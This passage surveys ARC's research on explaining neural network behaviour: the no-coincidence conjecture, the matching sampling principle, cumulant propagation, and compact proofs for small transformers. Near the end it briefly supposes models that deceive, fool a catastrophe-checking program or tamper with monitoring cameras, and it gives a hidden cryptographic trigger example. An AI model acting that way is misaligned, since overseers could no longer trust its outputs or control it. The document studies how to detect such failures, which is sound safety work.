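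Some rounds would probably fail to catch errors, because translations tend to produce highly structured circuits, which $V$ might also accept. ARC's researchers saw no clear reason for the assumption, though they found the stronger conjecture plausible if the computation the verifier needs may grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Neyman pointed out that if the computation grew only in proportion to the number of digits in the error rate, someone could set the error rate too low to allow even one mistake, and NP would equal coNP.

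The conjecture may never be settled. If NP equalled coNP, a suitable verifier would exist, so a disproof would show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. If the conjecture is true, ARC thinks it is probably independent of the standard axioms of set theory, which may not be enough to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

A counterexample is also hard to produce. If somebody proved that every circuit in some family had property $P$, a verifier that accepts formal proofs could use that proof as advice, with a few lines added for each circuit. Neyman notes that a disproof could still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying which one.

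### A version with a proof

ARC proved a no-coincidence principle in a simpler setting before it turned to circuits. The discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes random graphs with three groups of $n$ points, where a line joins any two points in different groups with probability about $1/\sqrt n$. For $n = 10{,}000$, this gives about 3 million lines and a million triangles, and the number of triangles typically varies by about 2,000. The theorem concerns graphs with at least on the order of $n^{1.75+\varepsilon}$ triangles, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, which is well over 10 million at this size. Every large enough graph of this kind has advice that a verifier can check in time proportional to the number of lines, while the probability that a random graph has any acceptable advice tends to zero.

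To see why, record the lines between two groups in a grid $A$ of zeros and ones, and do the same for the other two pairs with grids $B$ and $C$. The number of triangles is the trace of $ABC$. After subtracting the average density from $A$, the trace is at most

$$\|A\| \cdot \|B\|_F \cdot \|C\|_F.$$

The norm $\|A\|$ measures how strongly $A$ can stretch a list of numbers, and $\|B\|_F^2$ is the number of lines in $B$. In a random graph, the three factors are of order $n^{1/4}$, $n^{3/4}$ and $n^{3/4}$, so their product is of order $n^{1.75}$. A graph with many more triangles must have too many lines, very uneven numbers of lines per point, or an unusually large $\|A\|$. The verifier can check the first two without help. For the third, the advice gives a weight to each point in two of the groups, so that the lines between heavily weighted points show the excess.

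Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents, which are #P-hard to compute. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle properly. But they do show that an explanation can be much shorter than a list of everything it explains, since the advice contains only two weights for every three points yet accounts for millions of extra triangles.

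### From circuits to neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks that behave like random functions. Deep ReLU networks don't, because they give almost the same output for different inputs. For two perpendicular inputs of equal length, the correlation between their values in a very wide network is about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 as more layers are added.

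To keep the values at a stable size, Dunbar and Aaronson scale the weights to suit the activation function $\sigma$, the fixed function that each layer applies to every entry. If the correlation is $k$ before a layer, it becomes

$$\mathcal{C}(k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z_1)\sigma(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard normal variables and $z_1$ and $z_2$ have correlation $k$. At $k = 0$, this equals $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2 / \mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]$, so uncorrelated values stay uncorrelated only if $\sigma$ has an average of zero. In that case, $\mathcal{C}(k)$ is a weighted average of $k, k^2, k^3$ and so on, and repeated layers shrink it towards zero unless $\sigma$ is linear. The function tanh meets the condition, and so does ReLU after subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4.

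The result relies on an approximation for wide networks. It also gives only polynomially small dependence between outputs, whereas random reversible circuits give exponentially small dependence. Matching those circuits might require exponentially wide networks.

Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. Their version of $P$ is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an output with all entries negative. But this property is not rare. If the network behaves like a random function, the property holds with a probability of about $1/e$, because each of the $2^n$ possible inputs has a probability of $2^{-n}$ of giving an all-negative output. Acceptable advice would then have to exist for about 37% of networks and be absent for 99%, which is impossible. The conjecture is easy to repair, for example by considering only half of the output entries, which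 lowers the probability to about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$.

Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They suggest that a true conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and that a false one would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. The second inference is too strong, because the conjecture would be false even if, for each verifier, there were only one unexplained circuit at each of infinitely many sizes, and training might never produce anything like those circuits.

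Someone discussing ARC's post sketched a version for transformers, in which the surprising property is a low average error on text from some random process. This is closer to what ARC wants to explain, but it has the same weakness as the first formulation for circuits, because sampling measures average error well. Under standard assumptions about pseudorandomness, a fixed set of texts would give nearly the right average for every transformer of a given size, so the verifier would need no advice. Property $P$ avoids this weakness because it concerns what never happens, but a network's typical performance does not. ARC's matching sampling principle deals with averages directly.

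### Reasons for doubt

Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One objection is that some mathematical facts are true without any deeper reason, in line with Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. For example, a particular cellular automaton might happen to stop after exactly 100 steps.

ARC replies that such facts are not outrageous coincidences. Ten bits can specify 1,024 different cases, so if something has a 1% chance of happening in each, it should happen about ten times without any special reason. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is far too unlikely to expect by chance among that many cases. ARC thus replaces Gowers's requirement of naturalness with a count of cases, so the principle can be applied to arbitrary circuits.

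Random logic puzzles illustrate the difference. A random SAT problem with 100 variables and 1,000 three-term clauses typically has no solution. As such problems grow, proofs that they have no solution become exponentially long in some standard proof systems. But each assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is $2^{100} \times (7/8)^{1000}$, or about $10^{-28}$. We should therefore expect no solution, and the principle doesn't require a further reason.

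A related objection is that some short theorems have only astronomically long proofs, as Gödel showed. ARC answers that a reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians have a convincing informal argument for this, although the known proofs assume strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis. The critic responded that any system of informal arguments would have blind spots too. Even if so, these matter here only if they contain circuits with property $P$, and nobody has shown that they would.

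The principle might also hold only for systems that are compressible in some way. The conjecture would then be false, but trained networks could still have explanations if training favours compressible systems. The Alignment Research Center expects that a disproof might cause it to lose faith that neural networks can be explained and to change its research direction.

Even if the conjecture is true, it would not settle how much computation it takes to find explanations. Obfuscated circuits with property $P$ need not be counterexamples, because an explanation of the original circuit and a record of how it was obfuscated could serve as advice, even if no fast observer could find them.

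## Can an algorithm understand a network as cheaply as sampling it?

Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation, using that explanation might take longer than running the network many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this never has to happen. It is the most explicit set of limits anyone has proposed for full understanding, since it restricts the explanation's length, the time it takes to use and the error that remains.

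### The budget

Let $M$ be a network architecture whose weights are not yet set, and let $M_\theta$ be the network with weights $\theta$. The network takes two random bit strings, a context $c$ and an input $x$. The task is to estimate its average output over $x$ for a given $c$. If the output is 1 when something goes wrong and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of failure.

The Alignment Research Center states the principle as follows. For every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and for all weights $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

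- $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon)$ takes at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ forward passes' worth of time.
- On average over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

- It is mechanistic.

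The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples, because averaging $N$ samples divides the variance by $N$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the estimator must be as accurate as the average of 10,000 samples, in about the time that 10,000 forward passes take.

ARC limits the explanation's length for two reasons. It wants to build the explanation during training, and an explanation about as long as the weights can be updated about as quickly as the weights. ARC also thinks that an object containing much more structure than its own size would be the kind of outrageous coincidence that the no-coincidence principle rules out.

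### Why the context is random

Without the context, the explanation could include the average output, and the estimator could copy it. A 100-bit context has $2^{100}$ possible values, each with its own average, and no explanation of the permitted length can list them all. Even a 30-bit context would rule out a list for a network with a million 16-bit weights, because the list would have over a billion entries and the network takes up only 16 million bits.

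The principle doesn't require accuracy for every context, because a network might run the context as a computer program. The explanation can't depend on the context, so the estimator would have to analyse even the most difficult program without help.

### What "mechanistic" excludes

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivial, because sampling meets the limits on time and error without explaining anything. ARC has no formal definition of the word, but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

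Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator runs the network on 100 of its $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator must estimate it as $100/2^n$ because it has no information connecting those 100 inputs with the rest. If the network does output 1 on every input, the explanation has to include the reason.

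A mechanistic estimator may still choose inputs at random. In ARC's example, each whole number up to $2^{30}$ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 random numbers have a total score of 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that presumes the scores are unrelated and average zero instead divides 40 by $2^{30}$, which gives about 0.00000004. ARC claims that if this presumption is wrong, there is an argument showing that it is, which the estimator could receive as advice.

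Nobody can prove or refute the full principle while "mechanistic" has no definition. The Alignment Research Center still considers its opinions about what counts as mechanistic firm enough to guide its research. An algorithm that never runs the network clearly counts, so people can test the principle on particular kinds of network.

### Why only match sampling?

ARC defends the principle by arguing that an estimator does worse than sampling only if its explanation leaves out some structure. For the circuit "($x_1$ and $x_2$) and ($x_2$ and $x_3$)", an estimator that treats the two brackets as independent multiplies ¼ by ¼ and gets 1/16. The true probability that the circuit outputs 1 is 1/8, because this happens exactly when all three variables are 1. To correct the estimate, the explanation only needs to include the fact that the brackets share $x_2$.

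Some of a network's behaviour may have no structure. In the circuit from the first section, only ten of 100 input bits matter, and the outputs on the 1,024 combinations of those ten may be as good as random. The explanation names the ten bits, but the estimator still has to run the circuit on the combinations. If it can run only 512, it can assume that half of the remaining outputs are ones and half are zeros. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because this improvement is small, a principle that covers every network can't guarantee much more than matching sampling.

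Trained networks are highly structured, so ARC expects an estimator that always at least matches sampling to do far better than sampling on them. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic procedure can match any other estimation method, given a record of how training selected the weights. Such a procedure could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without playing them against each other.

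### One chance in $10^{18}$

The largest savings should come from rare events. In the first section's example, a catastrophe with a probability of $10^{-18}$ requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, and knowing this cuts the number of runs needed from about $10^{18}$ to three million. But three million runs would produce each condition only about once, which gives a rough estimate. Getting within about 10% would take about 300 occurrences of each condition, or 900 million runs. Direct sampling would need about 100 catastrophes for the same accuracy, or $10^{20}$ runs.

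The matching sampling principle doesn't guarantee any of this saving. With a budget of three million runs, it permits a typical error of $6 \times 10^{-13}$, which is more than half a million times the true probability. An estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it. The principle is therefore a very low standard for rare events, and its value depends on whether estimators that meet it do far better on structured networks, as ARC also expects.

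### Explaining while training

The basic principle is only that an explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version also limits the time needed to find it. Let $T$ be a training algorithm that turns random bits $s$ into weights $T(s)$. The bits determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples. According to this version, an explaining algorithm $E$ exists that turns the same bits into an explanation $E(s)$ and takes at most a constant factor longer than $T$. The error condition is the same as before, with $T(s)$ as the weights and $E(s)$ as the explanation, except that it averages over training runs as well as contexts.

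If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total computing time doubles, which ARC would consider a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. The basic principle is the special case where both algorithms have unlimited time, so $T$ can output the worst possible weights and $E$ the most helpful explanation.

The estimator has to accept the explanation without a proof that it is correct. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm has access to the training run, so it can report the high average, but it has no short proof of it.

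ARC considered requiring explanations that the estimator can check, and concluded that the estimator would then need more time, by a factor of the length of $\theta$ in bits. This is because someone who picks the most extreme of $2^k$ random functions gets one whose squared deviation from the expected average is roughly $k$ times the usual size. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, a limit of 10,000 forward passes would grow to about 160 billion, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

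Unverified explanations are good enough for a developer who runs the explaining algorithm, because the error condition guarantees accuracy on average over training runs. They are much less useful to an outsider who receives a finished network and its explanation from an untrusted source.

### One estimator for every architecture

Suppose the architecture is a universal Turing machine $U$, which can run any program. The weights $\theta$ are then the text of a program, and $U_\theta(c,x)$ is that program's output, with running time capped at a million steps. An estimator that satisfied the principle for $U$ would lead to one for every other architecture, because any network $M_\theta$ is equivalent to a program that contains its weights and fixed instructions for using them. This program is longer than $\theta$ only by a constant, so the estimator for $M$ can write it down and pass it to the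 estimator for $U$. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out such an estimator for $U$, because at any tolerance up to 1 the estimator has time for at least one full run.

In another version of the claim, which ARC calls "arguably bold", the random context is itself the program, and the estimator receives no explanation. Every program has some chance of coming up, so the estimator's answers must approach the truth for all of them as its time budget grows. It would probably have to search for each program's structure itself.

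The universal machine also suggests a way to prove the whole principle. ARC calls a program efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to its length and then run it. For example, a million weights made of one block of 1,000 repeated 1,000 times are efficiently compressible. An estimator that treated these weights as independent could be badly wrong, but the compressed version makes the repetition obvious. If all structure that can mislead an estimator can be compressed this way, a proof would need an estimator that works without advice on every program that isn't efficiently compressible. For any other program, the advice would be its compressed version, which the estimator would analyse instead.

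ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) points out a flaw in this approach. A network could begin by applying a one-way function to its stored weights and then use the results as its real weights. The results might have a lot of structure even though the stored weights look random, and nobody could quickly recover the stored weights from a short description of the results. The advice should then compress the results instead of the stored weights. More generally, the advice might describe a distribution from which the weights could be a typical random draw, much as sophistication separates structure from noise.

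### From a bell curve to an estimate

ARC's most successful mechanistic estimator is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. The method passes a summary of the possible values from layer to layer without ever running the network on an input.

Suppose the inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron with weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ computes $z = w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_nx_n$, which is also normal, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2 = w_1^2 + \cdots + w_n^2$. The ReLU replaces the negative half of the curve with zero, so its average output is

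$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma.$$

A neuron with weights 3 and 4, for example, has $\sigma = 5$ and an average output of about 2. The output layer multiplies these averages by its own weights and adds them up. If the network has only one hidden layer, this sum is exactly the network's average output, and the calculation takes about as long as one or two forward passes.

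With more hidden layers, the method becomes approximate. A neuron in the second layer adds up many ReLU outputs, none of which is normal. In a wide network with random weights, however, a sum of so many terms is close to normal. If it has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its average after the ReLU is about

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of it. The simplest version of the algorithm tracks each neuron's mean and a single average variance for the whole layer. It needs only about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

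A more accurate version also tracks covariances, which measure how far two neurons vary together. If a layer's inputs have the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, multiplying by the weights $W$ turns it into $W\Sigma W^\top$. The ReLU then multiplies the covariance of two different neurons by approximately the product of the probabilities that each is positive, which is ¼ if both means are zero. The exact formula has further terms, but they are small because different neurons in a wide random network have a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt n$. At width 256, the next term is typically about 2% of the main one.

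This shortcut fails for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. When the mean is zero, the shortcut gives $0.25\sigma^2$, but the true value is $(\tfrac12 - \tfrac1{2\pi})\sigma^2$, or about $0.34\sigma^2$. The algorithm therefore calculates variances separately and makes similar corrections for more complicated quantities that involve the same neuron more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed these corrections, the error stopped shrinking as networks became wider.

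Means and covariances describe a normal distribution completely. To capture departures from it, the algorithm tracks cumulants $\kappa$ of higher order. They follow from the rule that the average of a product is a sum over all ways of dividing its factors into groups, where each way contributes the product of its groups' cumulants. For two factors,

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \kappa(X)\,\kappa(Y) + \kappa(X,Y),$$

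so $\kappa(X)$ is the mean and $\kappa(X,Y)$ the covariance. If three variables have mean zero, their third-order cumulant is $\mathbb{E}[XYZ]$. All cumulants of order three or more are zero for a normal distribution.

Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ reduces the squared error to roughly $1/n^K$, but there are about $n^K$ of them. A layer of 256 neurons has almost 17 million cumulants of order three and 4.3 billion of order four, including those that are equal by symmetry. When $K$ is at least three, the algorithm can store the highest-order cumulants in a factorised form, which cuts storage and running time by a factor of about $n$.

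### Results for random networks

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of large width $n$ with independent random weights, cumulant propagation reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is slower by a factor of order $n$. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and a squared error that is at most of order $1/n^2$ but shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. It covers only polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe that it extends to most others.

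For ReLU networks, the evidence is experimental. Wu and colleagues counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic, and treated the average of about 17 billion samples as the true answer. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, they outperformed it at FLOP budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude and in some cases needed less than 1/100 as many FLOPs. Spreading the sampled inputs more evenly, a standard improvement on random sampling, improved the results by a factor of only 1 to 10.

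To test rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a neuron that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as many FLOPs as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was below 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, or about two in a million. It beat every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower. At still smaller probabilities, it did no better than guessing zero. These results are impressive for an algorithm that never runs the network, but they fall far short of handling probabilities of one in $10^{18}$.

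The algorithm becomes less accurate as depth increases, while sampling does not. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$ for a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, so doubling the depth at $K = 3$ could multiply the squared error by eight. With eight hidden layers of width 256, the fourth-order version was less accurate than sampling. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can increase the error. Nobody knows how to match sampling mechanistically when depth grows in proportion to width.

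Using fewer FLOPs also doesn't yet save much time. The algorithm ran faster than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but often slower on deeper ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to unoptimised code, which spends most of its time on a small share of the arithmetic. Their FLOP counts also leave out redundant operations that a better program would avoid.

In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues also used such estimates to train a network. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using the estimated average error instead of the error measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with similar computing power. This may be because sampling errors tend to cancel over many training steps, while an estimator's bias can push the network in the same direction at every step.

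### Other tests of the principle

ARC has tried to match sampling on other random objects as well as networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) covers three problems. The first is to estimate the probability that every output of a random one-layer ReLU network is positive. The second is to estimate how many assignments satisfy a random SAT problem with three terms per clause. ARC's algorithms for these two problems roughly match or outperform sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. The third is to estimate the permanent of a random grid of zeros and ones, which is the number of ways to pick one cell from each row and column so that every chosen cell contains a one. ARC's algorithm for this problem is further behind sampling.

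All these algorithms alternate between carrying out one stage of the computation, for example adding one more clause, and simplifying the result so that it doesn't grow exponentially. The difficulty is in deciding what to discard. Because the remaining clauses are random, the algorithm can work out in advance which features of the intermediate result are likely to affect the final answer.

Small language models have been a harder test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on transformers with one to four layers and about a million parameters. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next one. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about 100,000 forward passes.

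The most accurate methods used importance sampling. They drew inputs from a distribution that made the word more likely, then weighted each result to correct for this, without analysing the models' internal activations. A method that used activations came second, ahead of ordinary sampling. It split each sample's final activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them across samples, so 1,000 samples gave a million combinations.

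This is only weak evidence against the matching sampling principle. The method that came second used samples and looked at only the last hidden layer, so it wasn't mechanistic in ARC's sense. But the experiments show that a mechanistic estimator for language models would have to compete with methods much better than plain sampling.

Importance sampling has its own weakness, because it has to find inputs that come close to triggering the event. Suppose a model misbehaves only if a cryptographic function of its input begins with 60 zeros. Searching for such an input is impractical, but anyone who finds this test inside the model can estimate the probability of misbehavior as $2^{-60}$ without finding such an input.

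### From random weights to trained ones

None of the results on random networks required an explanation of the network, because a random network has no structure to explain. ARC compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation after each training step.

In a trained network, specific high-order cumulants may become important. A layer of 256 neurons has about a trillion fifth-order cumulants alone, so the estimator can't track them all. ARC suspects that advice could specify which ones to track.

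In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with networks that have one very wide hidden layer. Only the output weights are trained, and the output neuron has its own activation function. The average output therefore depends on the whole distribution of the sum entering this neuron, not just its mean. ARC writes the sum as a polynomial in the inputs and stores its coefficients in the explanation, where they fit if the hidden layer has more than $1/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. The estimator must then add up an infinite series of products of these coefficients. ARC could approximate the series by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for a faster method for layers that are merely large.

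Random recurrent networks may be an important intermediate step. Recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning they can run any program, so interesting structure can arise by chance in random ones. If the compression-based approach is sound, an estimator for these random networks would bring ARC much closer to an estimator for all networks.

In June 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote that many of the organisation's ideas about identifying structure were half-baked, because ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The researcher added that finding good examples in simple models of computation would be a major success, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

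### Inputs from the real world

The theorems assume that inputs follow a known formula, but nobody has a formula for the questions that people ask a chatbot. No analysis of the weights can show how many users want help with homework, so somebody has to measure it, and ARC accepts sampling for this purpose. ARC distrusts samples of a model's behaviour because training has selected the weights to look good and may have selected them to deceive. Users' questions have not been selected in this way, unless somebody has tampered with the data.

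The estimator would then use the data only to learn the distribution of inputs, and would work out the model's behaviour from the weights. This can make better use of the data than running the model on each example. Suppose the inputs to a single ReLU are normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is zero. Averaging the outputs on $T$ examples gives a squared error of about $0.34/T$. Estimating the mean from the same examples and applying the formula for the ReLU's average output gives about $0.25/T$, so this method needs about 27% fewer examples for the same error. The gain depends on knowing that the inputs are normal. For real text, ARC would need realistic assumptions about the distribution, and it has spent very little time on this problem.

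### What the plan still needs

ARC aims to prevent disasters that are too rare to show up in tests. It hopes to use the advice gathered during training to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate. This plan also requires a precise definition of good and bad outcomes. A program that checks the model's outputs for catastrophes could provide one, but a sufficiently capable model might learn to fool it.

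ARC therefore also wants a tool that detects when an output looks good for an unusual reason, for example because the model has tampered with the cameras that monitor it. According to the ARC researcher, nobody has managed to turn this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for just over a year, became sceptical of the whole programme and explained why in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He recalls that within minutes outsiders usually asked questions he couldn't answer, such as what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, what kind of object such an argument is, and whether explaining everything a model does isn't clearly impossible.

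Matolcsi left before ARC formulated the matching sampling principle, which answers some of these questions. Under this principle, an explanation is a string of bits about as long as the weights, and it is good enough if it lets an estimator do as well as sampling on random questions. The explanation doesn't have to cover every detail, because the estimator can use its allotted time on whatever has no structure.

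The principle gives much less guidance on how to find explanations. In its earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC named finding them as the natural candidate for its main technical risk, because it had no simple intuitive argument that the task was tractable. The theorem on random networks has not reduced that risk, since those networks contain no structure to find.

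## What has full understanding cost in very small networks?

Trained networks contain structure, and a few researchers have tried to explain all of it in networks small enough to study neuron by neuron. Some judged an explanation by what they could prove with it, and others by how much they still had to attribute to coincidence.

### Proving that a network is accurate

Someone who understands why a network gives the right answers should be able to prove its accuracy with less work than testing every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and on average these networks got 99.92% of all possible lists right. They also tested the approach on 604 more networks,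 for lists of various lengths.

Each network for lists of four has 8,320 weights and a single attention head. The head divides its attention among the numbers in the list, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number one smaller. It then adds to each possible answer's score in proportion to the attention on that number. In the list 49, 49, 49, 50, for example, the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, so the network still answers 50. The scoring step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such numbers.

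Gross and colleagues turned this account into a proof by combining a calculation on the weights with a general argument that, for any weights, the result never exceeds the true accuracy. A mistaken account of the mechanism can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend the method for evaluating explanations from any source, because it measures both accuracy and simplicity.

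Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. One runs the network on every list, one works through combinations of three numbers, and the other 100 are shorter proofs that involve only two numbers at a time. They measured a proof's length in FLOPs.

| Proof | FLOPs | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
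| Check pairs, with a correction for shared numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without the correction | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with a cruder error limit for one minor component | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |
| State that accuracy is at least zero | None | 0% |

The proof with three numbers works because, apart from small effects of position, whether the network answers correctly depends on a sum with one term for each number in the list. To cover the list 10, 20, 50, 30, it is enough to check lists such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30, because replacing both 10 and 20 with whichever is harder for the network cannot make the task easier. The last number stays fixed because the network gives its answer at that position. Checking only such lists reduces the number of cases from $64^4$, or 16.8 million, to the order of $64^3$, or 260,000.

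The shorter proofs treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst case for each. Together, these worst cases can be worse than anything the network can actually do. Suppose one part adds $y$ to a score and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 63. The total is always zero, but the separate worst cases add up to −63 because they use different values of $y$. The correction in the table moves the average effect of each $y$ from one part to the other before they are treated separately. It doubled the accuracy that Gross and colleagues could prove, with about the same amount of computation.

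The proof with three numbers takes about one four-millionth of the computation of running the network on every list. The accuracy it proves is within five percentage points of the true accuracy, but that still allows an error rate about 60 times the true one. Running the network on 10,000 random lists would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points, though without certainty.

Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour completely, once they accept the structure that a proof assumes. The count is $2^{30}$ for brute force, one score for each answer to each list, and between $2^{12}$ and $2^{14}$ for the other proofs in the table. That is far fewer than for brute force, but similar to the network's 8,320 weights. By this measure, the network was far from fully explained, even though its algorithm can be stated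 in two sentences.

### Why small errors ruin a proof

The attention pattern in these networks is very simple because it depends almost entirely on the size of each number. This effect is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But the network computes the pattern by multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

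A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1. Without information about their signs, a proof must allow for a total of 1. The gap compounds across layers. If each layer usually leaves an error about the same size but could double it, the proven limit on the error after 20 layers is about a million times the typical error.

To avoid this, someone would have to prove that the errors don't reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason why the errors don't. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to proving that the digits of π are evenly distributed, since in both cases an absence of structure is hard to prove. ARC concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks.

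ARC instead makes a best guess, assuming that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, did this for the network that finds the largest number. His analysis roughly follows the proof with three numbers, but it approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy. Unlike a proved lower limit, these estimates could be too high.

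Later work has improved compact proofs without removing the obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of networks for group operations led to a tighter limit in 2025 without a longer proof. It also addresses the problem that somebody had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. It describes how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error in the crosscoder's description of layer $l$, then

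$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\delta_l$ is the new error it introduces. Part of $\delta_l$ comes from features that act on the same neuron. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the features' combined effect on a typical neuron. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 80% and made its reconstructions about 20% less accurate. The method gives useful limits for single layers, but for the whole model the accumulated errors are still so large that it guarantees nothing.

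Other researchers have tried to prove narrower claims. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that facts about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, hold for all small changes to one input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check claims about small circuits, for example that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short reference program on a stated range of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that methods based on proof and verification still work only on small models.

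### Adding up the surprise

A compact proof has two scores, its length and the accuracy it guarantees, and there is no obvious way to combine them. Surprise accounting measures both sides in bits, so it can add them:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term is the number of coincidences noted in the explanation. The second is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the explanation assigns to what happened.

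ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without any explanation, each output is equally likely to be true or false, so the surprise is 256 bits.

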